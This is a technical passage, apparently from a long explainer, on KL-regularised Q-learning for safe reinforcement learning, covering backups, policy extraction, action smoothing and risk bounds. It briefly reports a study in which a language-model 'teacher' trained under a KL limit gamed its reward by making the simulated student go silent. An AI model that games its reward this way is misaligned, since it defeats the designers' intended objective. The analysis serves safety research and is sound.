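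The penalty for departing from the prior explains the longer route. The prior was uniform, so it stepped down a quarter of the time everywhere. At the edge, the agent had to rule that move out, and choosing equally among the other three gives a divergence from the prior of ln(4/3), or 0.29 nats. Fox and colleagues increased β by one millionth per step in this test, so after 250,000 steps β was 0.25, which corresponds to λ = 4. At the end of the run, ruling out the fatal move therefore added a penalty of about 1.15 per step, more than the penalty for the step itself, and the added penalty was larger earlier in the run. A few rows further up, the agent could move at random without danger and incur no such penalty, so a longer route had a lower total penalty.

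A safe behaviour policy removes this incentive to stay away from the edge. If π_b never steps off the cliff, an agent walking along the edge can avoid falling without departing from π_b, and so incurs no KL penalty for it. The KL-weighted backup favours a path further from the edge only if π_b keeps its distance, because walking along the edge would then depart from π_b, so a designer who wants a safety margin has to build it into the behaviour policy.

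The agents in both experiments also learned about the cliff by falling off it, so their data included the large negative rewards. An agent trained only on safe data has no such experience, so the weights from π_b alone must keep it away from the cliff, as the −100 reward did in the textbook.

### Soft Q-learning and the uniform policy

Soft Q-learning is a better-known relative of the formula. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) developed a version of it for continuous actions. The agent earns a bonus for acting unpredictably, proportional to its policy's entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a). Entropy is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and is highest, at ln n, when all n actions are equally likely. The aim is to learn every good way of doing a task instead of only the best one, which helps with exploration and gives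 a useful starting point for learning related tasks.

With a finite number of actions, soft Q-learning values the next state at λ ln Σ exp(Q(a)/λ). This is the KL-weighted formula without the weights. The two are connected by the identity

D_KL(π ‖ uniform) = ln n − H(π)

so a charge for departing from the uniform policy is the same as a bonus for entropy, apart from the constant ln n. If π_b is uniform, the KL-weighted value equals the soft value minus λ ln n.

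Replacing the hard maximum with a smooth one offers no protection without the weights in π_b. In the example with L, R and U, soft Q-learning values the state at 2.00 with λ = 0.1 and at 2.44 with λ = 1, so the untried action dominates just as it does with the ordinary maximum. Subtracting the constant lowers these values to 1.89 and 1.34, which are still well above the 0.9 of the best action in the data.

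Lim and colleagues say that the constant only shifts the Q-values and leaves the learned policy unchanged. This is correct for tasks that never end, the setting of their theory, because the agent receives the constant at every step whatever it does. In a task that can end, soft Q-learning adds the constant only until the episode ends, which can change the learned policy. Suppose a grid has four moves, no holes and a reward of 1 at the goal, with λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. An agent that wanders at random forever collects an entropy bonus of 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.139, at every step, for a discounted total of 1.39. This exceeds the reward at the goal, so the soft agent does better by avoiding the goal. In the KL-weighted version with a uniform π_b, endless wandering has a value of 0, so the agent heads for the goal. The KL form is therefore better suited to problems that can end, such as FrozenLake and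 CartPole.

### The deep-network version

When they use a neural network instead of a table, Lim and colleagues build on the deep Q-network (DQN), the standard way to combine Q-learning with neural networks. DQN keeps two copies of the network. The online network, with parameters θ, changes at every step. The target network, with parameters θ′, stays fixed for a while so that the targets used to train the online network don't shift with every update.

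At each step the agent takes an action from π_b and stores the transition in a replay memory. It then draws a random batch of B stored transitions, calculates a target y for each one with the target network, and adjusts θ to reduce the squared error

L(θ) = (1/2B) Σ ( y − Q_θ(s, a) )²

Every C steps it copies θ into θ′. The only change from DQN is in the formula for the target:

y = r + γ λ ln Σ π_b(a | s′) exp( Q_θ′(s′, a)/λ )

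where Lim and colleagues again use the smoothed policy in place of π_b. In the offline variant, the batches come from the dataset of safe records.

The new target adds little computation because the target network already produces a Q-value for every discrete action, so only the probabilities of π_b in the next state are needed as well. However, the exponentials can overflow. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the Q-values of a good CartPole policy approach 100, and exp(100) is too large for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use. Subtracting the largest Q-value before taking exponentials and adding it back after the logarithm prevents the overflow without changing the result.

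### Continuous actions

When the action is a force between −1 and 1, the sum over actions becomes an integral, and for a Q-function in the form of a neural network the integral has no simple formula. But the sum was an average all along, since it weights exp(Q/λ) by the probabilities of π_b. Lim and colleagues therefore estimate it as one would estimate any average. They draw N actions a₁, …, a_N from the behaviour policy in the next state and calculate

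y ≈ r + γ λ ln[ (1/N) Σ exp( Q_θ′(s′, aᵢ)/λ ) ]

The agent only looks up the Q-values of these actions and doesn't carry them out.

This estimate is too low on average. The average inside the brackets is unbiased, but its logarithm isn't, because the logarithm flattens as it rises, so an overestimate raises it by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it. For example, if the average inside the brackets is equally likely to be 1 or 9, the correct value is ln 5 ≈ 1.61, but the average of ln 1 and ln 9 is about 1.10.

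With N = 1 the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the target becomes r + γ Q(s′, a₁) for a single action from π_b. This is the SARSA target, and its average over many samples is the Expected SARSA target. λ has disappeared from the formula, so with one sample the designer's choice of λ has no effect on the Q-values. Larger samples move the target from the average under π_b towards the KL-weighted value. The example with L and R can show how fast, if the agent estimates the value from samples with λ = 0.1 instead of calculating it exactly:

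| Sampled actions, N | Average estimate of the next state's value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 0.676 |
| 10 | 0.769 |
| Exact formula | 0.784 |

Ten samples are nearly enough here because R is common. If the good action had a probability of 1 in 100, a sample of ten would include it less than 10% of the time, so most targets would not include its value. A small sample therefore makes the method more conservative than λ alone would make it, especially for rare actions. This bias does not protect against errors in the Q-function. If the network overestimates the value of a rare force, any target whose sample includes that force will be too high.

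To get around the sampling problem, Haarnoja and colleagues draw actions from any convenient distribution q and divide each exponential by the action's probability density under q, which corrects for drawing some actions too often and others too rarely. A uniform q is simple but works poorly when the action has many dimensions. They prefer to sample from the agent's current policy, which they say gives an unbiased estimate. The reason is that the optimal soft policy is proportional to exp(Q/λ), so every sample from it gives the same number after the division, and one sample is enough. The corresponding choice for the KL-weighted backup would be to sample from p, the policy that solves the trade-off. Lim and colleagues don't have that policy at this stage, because they finish training the Q-function before they fit a policy to it.

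The sampling also differs between the text and the algorithm listings. In the text, the N actions come from the smoothed behaviour policy, which for continuous actions is a normal distribution around the action that π_b would choose. In the listings, they come from π_b itself. For the mean-noise policy the two can amount to the same thing, because that policy already adds Gaussian noise to a chosen action, and the appendix treats this noise as the smoothing. For the distributional policy, which outputs a noise level for each state, extra smoothing would widen the range of sampled actions. In states where π_b has little noise, the target would then depend more on actions that are rare in the data, whose Q-values are the least reliable.

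## From learned values to a policy

The KL-weighted backup assumes that in the next state the agent will follow whichever policy best trades value against departure from π_b. Once training ends, the agent can simply follow that policy everywhere. This is how Lim and colleagues define the learned policy:

π(a | s) = π_b(a | s) exp( Q(s, a)/λ ) / Z(s)

Here Z(s) is the sum of the numerators over all actions. (They use the smoothed behaviour policy in this formula too, but its effect is easier to see after the plain version.)

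This is the policy p from the derivation of the backup, now used to choose actions in every state.

### The behaviour policy, reweighted

The learned policy is the behaviour policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the action's value. The odds of R against L in the earlier example show this most clearly:

π(R)/π(L) = (0.3/0.7) × exp(0.4/λ)

The first factor comes from the behaviour policy, and the second from the difference between the Q-values of 0.9 and 0.5.

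| λ | Probability of L | Probability of R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | about 10⁻¹⁷ | almost 1 |

At λ = 10 the agent behaves almost exactly like π_b, and at λ = 0.01 it always takes the better action. Each increase of λ in an action's Q-value multiplies its odds by e, about 2.7, so a small λ makes the policy sensitive to errors in the Q-values. An error of 0.3 in the difference between two Q-values changes the odds by a factor of 20 at λ = 0.1, but only by a factor of 1.35 at λ = 1.

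The weights from π_b protect the agent only if it uses them when it acts. An agent that just took the action with the highest Q-value would choose the untried action U whenever U's Q-value was too high, even if the backup had excluded U throughout training.

The same formula appears in work on language models, where an action is the choice of the next token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) derives it as the best policy for a given Q-function under a KL penalty. *Q-SFT* (2024) derives it from a slightly different problem, in which the agent maximises value while keeping its average KL divergence from the behaviour policy within a fixed limit. In that case, λ is set so that the average divergence equals the limit.

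### Two stages of training

Lim and colleagues finish training the Q-function and freeze it before they construct the policy. Many other methods, such as soft actor–critic, update a Q-function and a policy together because each update depends on the other. The KL-weighted backup doesn't need a separate policy, since its formula already gives the value that the best policy would achieve.

When there are a few discrete actions, the second stage needs no training. The agent looks up the Q-values in its current state, multiplies the probabilities and samples an action. *Q-SFT* does much the same with a language model, combining two sets of learned probabilities at inference time.

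Separating the stages prevents a bad policy from corrupting the Q-values. It also lets a designer fit several policies to one Q-function without collecting more data. However, the Q-values are calculated as if the agent will follow the ideal policy from the next step on. If the fitted policy only approximates the ideal one, its return minus the KL penalty will be lower than the Q-values predict, and the second stage does not correct this overestimate.

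Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, studied methods that learn from fixed datasets and train the value function before the policy. Across eight environments and 15,488 training runs, they varied the amount of data available to each stage. How they extracted the policy often affected performance more than how they learned the values.

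In Park and colleagues' comparison, weighted cloning, which imitates the recorded actions and gives the better ones more weight, lost most often. A more direct method trains the policy to choose actions with higher Q-values and penalises it for straying from the recorded actions. This method matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings, and scored 191 against 99 in one simulated walking task. Lim and colleagues' losses for continuous actions resemble the one used in this direct method.

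### Fitting a policy to continuous actions

For continuous actions, Z(s) is the same intractable integral as in the backup, and sampling from the ideal policy is difficult. Lim and colleagues replace it with a surrogate, a normal distribution whose mean comes from a neural network with parameters φ:

π_φ(a | s) = N( μ_φ(s), σ₂² I )

The standard deviation σ₂ is fixed, so training only has to choose the mean. It does this by minimising the KL divergence from the surrogate to the ideal policy, averaged over a set of states. For one state, the divergence is

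average over a from π_φ of [ ln π_φ(a | s) − ln π_b(a | s) − Q(s, a)/λ ] + ln Z(s)

Only the two middle terms affect training. The term ln Z(s) doesn't depend on φ, and the average of ln π_φ is constant because shifting a normal distribution without changing its width doesn't change its entropy.

If the behaviour policy is a controller's action μ_b(s) plus noise of standard deviation σ_M, the term in ln π_b becomes a squared distance. The loss for one state and one random draw w from N(0, σ₂² I) is then

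‖ μ_φ(s) + w − μ_b(s) ‖² / (2σ_M²) − Q( s, μ_φ(s) + w )/λ

For the distributional behaviour policy, whose noise varies from state to state, the loss keeps the log-likelihood:

−ln π_b( μ_φ(s) + w | s ) − Q( s, μ_φ(s) + w )/λ

Training sums these losses over a batch of states and noise values and adjusts φ by gradient descent. Both losses move the policy towards the behaviour policy and towards higher Q-values.

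If Q rises in a straight line with slope g near the controller's action, the best mean is μ_b(s) + σ_M² g/λ. Suppose the controller pushes with a force of 0.6, σ_M is 0.2 and g is 1. With λ = 1 the learned policy pushes with 0.64, and with λ = 0.1 it pushes with 1.0, the strongest force allowed. The shift also depends on the noise of the behaviour policy, and halving σ_M has the same effect as multiplying λ by four.

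This calculation also shows that the learned policy can choose actions outside the common range. A force of 1.0 is two standard deviations from the controller's choice, and once σ₂ adds its noise, about half of the sampled forces exceed 1. Unless the implementation clips those forces first, the Q-function has no data on them. Park and colleagues, who were measuring reward, count the ability to move beyond the recorded actions as an advantage over weighted cloning, which always stays between them. But moving beyond the recorded actions is a risk when they define the safe region.

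The direction of the KL divergence helps when a bad action lies between two good ones. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, so its ideal policy may have two peaks with almost no probability between them. Minimising the divergence from the surrogate to the ideal policy heavily penalises any probability the surrogate puts in that gap, so a narrow surrogate settles on one side. Weighted cloning with the same normal distribution would average the two good actions and could steer the car at the obstacle.

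The surrogate also has the drawback of using the same spread, σ₂, in every state, whereas a distributional behaviour policy can adapt its noise to the state. The agent could avoid this by always taking the mean action after training.

### Which states the policy learns from

To compute the losses, Lim and colleagues sample states from a zero-mean normal distribution, N(0, σ₁² I), rather than from the replay memory, which holds thousands of states from the first stage. They argue that the objective depends only on the distribution of states, and that a Gaussian is a simple choice.

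If the policy network had unlimited capacity and the Q-function were accurate, the choice of training states would hardly matter, because the best action in one state doesn't depend on which other states are in the batch. But the Q-function has learned only from states that π_b visited. In other states its values are extrapolations, and the policy learns to maximise them.

CartPole shows how large the mismatch can be. The angle is in radians, so the 9-degree limit is 0.157. If σ₁ is 1 and the program doesn't rescale the states, about seven in eight of the sampled poles lean more than 9 degrees, and five in six lean so far that the episode would already have ended. A single σ₁ can't suit both the angle and the cart's position. Setting it to 0.05 would keep nearly all the angles within the limit, but would also keep nearly every cart within 0.15 units of the centre of a track that extends 2.4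 units each way. Lim and colleagues don't report the value they used.

None of this endangers anything during training, since the sampled states exist only in the computer, but it affects what the policy learns. A network of limited size trained mostly on impossible pole states may fit the possible ones less well, and errors in Q at impossible states can also shift the network's actions at nearby possible ones.

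Training the policy on more than the recorded states could help. Park and colleagues found that policies trained on fixed data often failed because they acted badly in states that the data didn't cover. When the agents continued learning online in six tasks, the policies often became more accurate in the states the agents now visited but not on the original data. Using a frozen Q-function to adjust the policy in newly visited states also improved results in many tasks, so Q-values can be useful somewhat beyond the data. But the agents had reached those states by acting, so the states are likely to be much closer to the data than random draws from a Gaussian would be.

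The distributional loss has a further problem away from the data. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) fitted neural networks to expert records by maximum likelihood, as Lim and colleagues do for their dataset-based policies. In a task where a robot hand opens a door, the network's predicted variance was small near the records and fell almost to zero elsewhere, so its predictions were narrowest where it had no data.

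The log-likelihood term divides by the behaviour policy's variance, σ_b². If the policy's action differs from the behaviour mean by 0.2, the squared-distance part of the loss is 2 when σ_b is 0.1, but 20,000 when σ_b is 0.001. A single unfamiliar state can then outweigh thousands of ordinary ones and pull the policy towards a mean that is only a guess. The mean-noise loss avoids this because its σ_M is fixed.

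Rudner and colleagues solve the problem by using a Gaussian process instead, whose variance grows away from the records. The higher variance relaxes the penalty there, which suits their agents because they keep exploring and can find out what unfamiliar actions do. This works less well for Safe-Support Q-learning, whose agent would be free to follow the Q-function where nobody has checked it.

Drawing states from the replay memory would remove most of these difficulties without drawbacks. Lim and colleagues say in their appendix that their offline version trains both the Q-function and the policy on batches from the safe dataset, which would have this effect, but the printed loss still uses states drawn from a Gaussian.

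### Smoothing gives untried actions a chance

The smoothed behaviour policy mixes π_b with a small share η of the uniform distribution. With n actions,

π̃_b(a | s) = (1 − η) π_b(a | s) + η/n

Lim and colleagues say that the smoothing doesn't affect safety in practice, because the agent collects its data with the unsmoothed π_b. This is correct for training, but their formula for the learned policy contains π̃_b, so after training the agent may take actions that π_b never takes.

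With η = 0.05, the probabilities of L, R and U in the example change from 0.7, 0.3 and 0 to about 0.682, 0.302 and 0.017. How often the learned policy takes U then depends on a Q-value that no experience has corrected:

| Q-values of L, R and U | λ | Learned probability of U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.9, 0 | 0.1 | 0.0000065 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0 | 1 | 0.009 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 2 | 0.1 | 0.9997 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 2 | 1 | 0.062 |
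| −5, −3, 0 | 1 | 0.46 |

If U keeps an initial value of 0 while the other actions earn positive rewards, the agent almost never takes U when λ is small. At λ = 1 it still takes U about once in 110 visits to the state, which is too often if U leads off a cliff. If the network wrongly gives U a value of 2, a small λ instead makes the agent take U almost every time.

The last row shows the step-cost problem again, without a neural network. The learned values of L and R are correct, at −5 and −3, but U still has its initial value of 0, and the agent takes U almost half the time.

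All these cases follow from one rule. U becomes more likely than another action a when

Q(U) − Q(a) > λ ln( π̃_b(a) / π̃_b(U) )

For R in this example, the logarithm is about 2.9. U overtakes R if its Q-value exceeds R's by more than about 0.29 at λ = 0.1, or about 2.9 at λ = 1. The difference in the last row of the table is 3, which is just enough.

The threshold depends on the logarithm of η, so dividing η by ten raises it by only 2.3λ. To keep U from overtaking R when Q(U) is 2 and λ is 0.1, η would have to be below about 0.000015.

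The false value also enters the training targets. With Q(U) = 2 and λ = 0.1, smoothing raises the value of the next state from 0.784 to 1.591, so the target rises from 0.705 to 1.43. The agent then overestimates the value of earlier states and learns to head for the state in which it will choose U.

Gaussian noise is less vulnerable to this than uniform smoothing. An action k standard deviations from the controller's choice has a log density k²/2 lower, so its Q-value must be λk²/2 higher to offset this. The required difference is 12.5λ at five standard deviations and keeps growing with distance. Under uniform smoothing, the penalty for a policy that always takes U is at most λ ln(n/η), or 4.1λ here, however dangerous U is.

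### Close to an approximation

The smoothed policy differs very little from π_b, with D_KL(π_b ‖ π̃_b) only 0.017 nats in the example. Yet any policy that ever takes U has infinite divergence from π_b itself. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove more generally in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can be arbitrarily close to an approximation of a trusted policy and still be infinitely far from the trusted policy.

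Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with a base policy that a model has learned by imitation, like the behaviour policy that Lim and colleagues fit to safe records. A careful imitator can't rule out actions it hasn't seen, so it gives them some probability, and a reward-maximising agent can exploit this. Cohen and colleagues tested the idea with a language model that played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited the total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

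With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. It used much of the allowance to start the silence and little to continue it. With 10 nats it did the same less reliably. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) would behave this way, so the agent was probably much further from real teachers than from the model of them. The experiment involved no physical danger, and its reward was chosen to be imperfect, but it shows an agent amplifying behaviour that an imitator had merely failed to rule out.

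### Keeping untried actions out

The simplest remedy is to drop the smoothing. The KL-weighted backup doesn't need it, since an action with probability zero contributes nothing to the backup. For a hand-written policy with exact zeros, such as the one for FrozenLake, using π_b in both the target and the learned policy removes U completely. When U is bad anyway, the lost share of probability changes the state's value by only about 0.017λ.

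A fitted network gives no action a probability of exactly zero, so the designer can instead choose a threshold and mask (forbid) any action whose probability under π_b falls below it. The mask must apply both when the agent acts and when it computes the target. If the agent applies it only when acting, it avoids U but keeps the inflated values. In the example, it would still value the state at 1.591, although it can get at most 0.9 there without U, and it might pass up another state worth 1.

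Pessimistic initial values work without a list of forbidden actions. As *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) points out, a starting value of zero is pessimistic when the only reward is for reaching a goal, but optimistic when the agent is penalised for mistakes along the way. With a penalty of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, no policy can have a return below −10. Starting the Q-values at −10 instead of zero reduces the learned probability of U in the last row of the table from 0.46 to about 0.00004.

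Adding a positive constant to every reward can have a similar effect. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that this is equivalent to lowering the initial values. In a task that can end, however, the constant also rewards the agent for delaying the end, so lowering the initial values in the table directly is safer.

Neither approach is reliable with a neural network, because training on other actions soon changes the network's initial values. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) makes this point about high initial values, and it applies to low ones too.

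Another option is to change how the policy uses the values. For learning from fixed data, *Value Flows* (2025) samples N actions from a cloned behaviour policy and takes the one with the highest Q-value. An action can be chosen only if it is in the sample, so its probability is at most N times its probability under the cloned policy, whatever its Q-value. With N = 10 and the smoothed policy of the example, the agent would take U about 15% of the time when Q(U) is 2, compared with 99.97% under the KL formula at λ = 0.1. That is still far too often for a fatal action, but if the cloned policy gave an action a probability of one in a billion, the agent would take it with a probability below one in 100 million.

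A stricter penalty would also help. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses policies that imitate only successful attempts and finds that this implicitly limits their chi-squared divergence from the behaviour policy, Σ π(a)²/π_b(a) − 1. If a policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy takes with probability 1/60, its chi-squared divergence is 59 but its KL divergence is only 4.1. A chi-squared penalty therefore discourages reliance on rare actions much more strongly, but it also leads to smaller improvements over the behaviour policy.

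Cohen and colleagues propose the opposite of smoothing. Their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the trusted policy assigns to it. If one model gives L, R and U probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives 0.65, 0.3 and 0.05, the imitator uses 0.65, 0.3 and 0. It asks a human for help with the remaining probability of 0.05. As long as the true policy is among the plausible models, any policy within a given KL divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the trusted policy, and it cannot take an action that the trusted policy never takes. The exact method requires too much computation to run, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test.

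## What can be proved

Claims about values and claims about safety need separate proofs. A proof that the updates converge, or that the resulting policy earns a certain amount of reward, does little to show that the policy stays in the safe set or rarely leaves it, because Q-values learned from safe data contain no information about danger. Lim et al. and Fox et al. both prove that the KL-weighted backup has exactly one solution. Neither paper bounds the reward the learned policy gives up or its chance of leaving the safe set, but short arguments from their formulas give both bounds.

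### One solution

Suppose that a computer applies the backup to the whole table at once, replacing every Q-value with its expected target. Take two different tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and let d be the largest difference between corresponding entries. Then Q₁ ≤ Q₂ + d everywhere, so for any next state

λ ln Σ π_b(a) exp(Q₁(a)/λ) ≤ λ ln Σ π_b(a) exp((Q₂(a) + d)/λ) = d + λ ln Σ π_b(a) exp(Q₂(a)/λ)

The last step works because exp(d/λ) is a factor of every term in the sum. The same holds with Q₁ and Q₂ swapped, so the two values of the next state differ by at most d. The targets have the same reward and multiply the next state's value by γ, so they differ by at most γd.

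An operation is called a γ-contraction if it always reduces the largest difference between two tables to at most γ times its previous size. If the backup left two tables unchanged, the largest difference d between them would satisfy d ≤ γd, so d would have to be zero. The backup therefore has a single fixed point, and repeated backups approach it from any starting table. With γ = 0.9, a hundred rounds reduce any initial error to less than 0.003% of its size. With γ = 0.99, reducing it to 1% takes about 460 rounds.

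Fox and colleagues published this result for G-learning. Lim and colleagues prove it again by writing both values as maxima over policies, so that the KL terms cancel when they compare the same policy under the two tables. The rate doesn't depend on λ or on whether π_b is safe.

### From backups to learning

A learning agent sees one transition at a time and never computes an expected target. Lim and colleagues say that their algorithm converges under standard assumptions and that earlier techniques can prove this, but they omit the proof. Fox and colleagues list the conditions under which G-learning converges with a fixed β. The random errors in the targets must be finite, and the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit meets the second condition, but a constant rate does not. The agent must also visit every state-action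 pair infinitely often, which is impossible for unsafe actions if the data contain only safe ones.

Without smoothing, a weaker condition is enough, although neither paper states it. In a set of states that is invariant under π_b, the agent learns the correct values for the state-action pairs that π_b supports if π_b keeps returning to each of them. The target for each pair depends only on other such pairs, because the next state is in the set and unsupported actions have zero weight. The pairs therefore form a smaller learning problem with its own contraction.

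Smoothing makes this smaller problem depend on the untried actions. If the Q-values are stored in a table, the updates can still converge, but their limit depends on the initial values of those actions. The published fixed point also assumes correct expected targets for those actions, which the agent has no data to estimate.

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, calculates how much data an agent needs to get within a given error of the best reward after penalties. In ordinary reinforcement learning, halving the error takes about four times as many samples. With a KL penalty, it takes only about twice as many once the error is smaller than the penalty weight λ. Liu also proves that, over a wide range of errors, no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The advantage disappears if the designer makes λ tiny to approximate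 the best unpenalised policy.

This result assumes a simulator that returns a sample for any state and action on request, and the algorithm samples every state-action pair. A safe learner could apply the result to the supported actions alone, but it would have to wait for π_b to take them.

### At least as good as the reference policy

Lim and colleagues describe the exact learned policy as the one that maximises expected discounted reward minus λ times the discounted sum of its KL divergences from the reference policy. An improvement guarantee follows immediately. The reference policy has no divergence from itself, so its penalised return is just its ordinary return. If V^π is the learned policy's return and K is its discounted total divergence, then

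V^π − λK ≥ V^{π_b}

Since K can't be negative, the learned policy earns at least as much as the reference policy from every starting state.

The exact size of the gain is also available. The derivation of the backup showed that in a single decision, a policy's penalised value falls short of the best one by λ times its KL divergence from the best policy. The same identity appears in Zhang (2026), *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. Liu gives the version for whole trajectories and credits it to earlier work. There the shortfall is λ times the discounted sum of these divergences along the policy's own trajectories. Applying this to π_b and rearranging gives

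V^π − V^{π_b} = λ(K + K′)

where K′ is the discounted total divergence in the other direction, from π_b to the learned policy, along the trajectories of π_b. In the example with L and R at λ = 0.1, the two divergences are 1.00 and 1.64 nats. Their sum times λ is 0.264, which matches the rise in the average Q-value from 0.62 to 0.884.

*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) gives a related guarantee of steady improvement for an algorithm that updates two policies in turn, each time penalising one for departing from the other.

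With smoothing, however, the reference is the smoothed policy, which can be much worse than π_b. Suppose an agent walks along a ledge where one of the four moves is fatal. With η = 0.05, the smoothed policy has a 1.25% chance of making that move at each step, so it survives 100 steps only 28% of the time. π_b may never fall, but the learned policy is no longer guaranteed to match it.

### How much reward the penalty costs

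The natural standard for the learned policy is the best policy that uses only actions π_b supports. If this policy always takes an optimal supported action, and each action it takes has probability at least p under π_b, then its divergence from π_b is at most ln(1/p) per step.

A Q-value takes the first action as given, so the penalties start with the second. They add up to at most λ ln(1/p) × (γ + γ² + …), or γλ ln(1/p)/(1 − γ). The learned policy's penalised return is at least as high as the best supported policy's, and its ordinary return is at least as high as its penalised one. For any state and supported action, therefore,

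Q_best − Q_learned ≤ γλ ln(1/p)/(1 − γ)

For λ = 0.1, p = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 2.7. If the reward is at most 1 per step, the highest possible return is 10, so this is a weak guarantee. Reducing the limit to 0.1 would require a λ of about 0.004. Liu states a similar bound for a uniform reference policy, with the logarithm of the number of actions in place of ln(1/p).

The actual loss is often much smaller than the bound. The bound assumes that every step needs the rarest action, but a good route might need only three rare actions and otherwise follow π_b's usual ones, for a total penalty of about 0.9. The bound also counts the whole penalty as lost reward. In the single choice between L and R at λ = 0.1, always taking R incurs a penalty of 0.12, but the learned policy loses only 0.016 in average Q-value because it takes R 96% of the time.

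These results favour a small λ. The reasons to choose a larger one are that the Q-values may contain errors and that, when π_b is not perfectly safe, a small λ risks amplifying its rare mistakes.

### Safety from shared support

Suppose there is no smoothing and π_b is perfectly safe, meaning that every action it supports in an invariant set of safe states keeps the agent in that set. Then the learned policy also stays in the set, for any λ above zero.

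The proof uses only the formula for the learned policy, which multiplies each π_b(a | s) by exp(Q(s, a)/λ)/Z(s). This factor is positive and finite, so an action with probability zero under π_b also has probability zero under the learned policy. The induction showing that π_b stays in the set therefore also applies to the learned policy.

The theorem holds for any finite Q-values, even if they are wrong, untrained or random. Lim and colleagues don't state it, although it supports their idea of restricting the agent to safe support. Cohen and colleagues make the underlying point that an outcome that is impossible under the base policy remains impossible under any policy with finite KL divergence from the base policy.

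Other measures of distance, such as total variation, lack this property. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, so a limit of 0.1 would let an agent take U 10% of the time even if π_b never takes it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy, an agent under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that maximise its reward, which is dangerous if the reward is flawed.

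The safety theorem depends on shared support, not on the size of the KL divergence. Suppose R is safe but π_b takes it only once in a billion visits. A policy that always takes R diverges from π_b by 20.7 nats but is still safe. The smoothed policy has zero divergence from itself, yet it takes U on 1.7% of visits.

### When the behaviour policy is almost safe

Few real controllers have exactly zero risk. Suppose π_b reaches an unsafe state in a fraction ε of episodes (this ε is not the exploration rate of ε-greedy), and the learned policy does so in a fraction δ. Let K now be the undiscounted sum of the learned policy's KL divergences from π_b at each step of an episode, averaged over the learned policy's episodes. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so K also equals the KL divergence between their distributions over whole episodes.

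Sorting the episodes into "safe" and "unsafe" discards information, and discarding information can't increase a KL divergence. Therefore

δ ln(δ/ε) + (1 − δ) ln((1 − δ)/(1 − ε)) ≤ K

The terms δ ln δ + (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) add up to at least −ln 2, and the term −(1 − δ) ln(1 − ε) is never negative. This leaves δ ln(1/ε) − ln 2 ≤ K, or

δ ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/ε)

For ε = 0.001 and K = 1, the bound is 0.245. The more exact inequality above it gives about 0.22, which a policy can reach. If π_b takes a fatal action with probability 0.001 in a single decision, a policy that takes it with probability 0.22, or 220 times as often, diverges from π_b by about 1 nat.

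| Risk under π_b, ε | Total divergence K, in nats | Bound on the new risk | Highest attainable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.037 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 0.535 | 0.53 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.123 | 0.095 |
| 0.000001 | 3 | 0.267 | 0.26 |

Making π_b a thousand times safer only halves the bound, because the bound depends on the logarithm of ε. At ε = 0.001, a divergence of 6.9 nats allows an accident with probability 1, and keeping the new policy's risk below 1% requires a total divergence below 0.014 nats over the whole episode.

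These are worst cases. If the fatal action has an accurate, very low Q-value, the learned policy takes it less often than π_b does. But the agent doesn't learn from safe data that the action is fatal. At λ = 0.1, an overestimate that puts the fatal action's Q-value 0.56 above the safe action's raises its probability from 0.001 to 0.22.

### How much divergence the penalty allows

The KL penalty doesn't keep the divergence below any fixed number. Rearranging the improvement inequality gives a limit on the discounted divergence:

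K ≤ (V^π − V^{π_b})/λ

If the learned policy earns 10 more than π_b and λ is 0.1, this limit is 100 nats, far above the 6.9 nats at which an accident can be certain when ε is 0.001. The penalty permits more divergence when there is more reward to gain. Lowering the limit to 0.014 nats for the same gain would require a λ of about 700, which would leave the agent little room to improve on π_b.

Discounting weakens the limit further. Fox and colleagues treat the discounted sum as an undiscounted sum over an imagined episode that ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. The bound on risk therefore applies to the probability of reaching an unsafe state before this random ending. With γ = 0.99, fewer than 1% of imagined episodes last 500 steps, so dangerous behaviour near the end of a real 500-step episode barely affects the discounted divergence. The undiscounted divergence over that episode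 can be up to about 150 times as large as the discounted divergence.

Cohen and colleagues ran into the same trade-off when they trained the language model that played a teacher. With a constant penalty per token, the agent ignored the penalty once it found a strategy with a high enough reward. A penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything useful. They therefore built a policy network that enforced a fixed limit on total divergence per conversation. This limit is much more useful for the safety bound than a penalty, because the designer chooses K directly.

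### When the reference is an imitator

A fixed limit can still fail if the reference policy is an imitation of the trusted one. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour and gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs.

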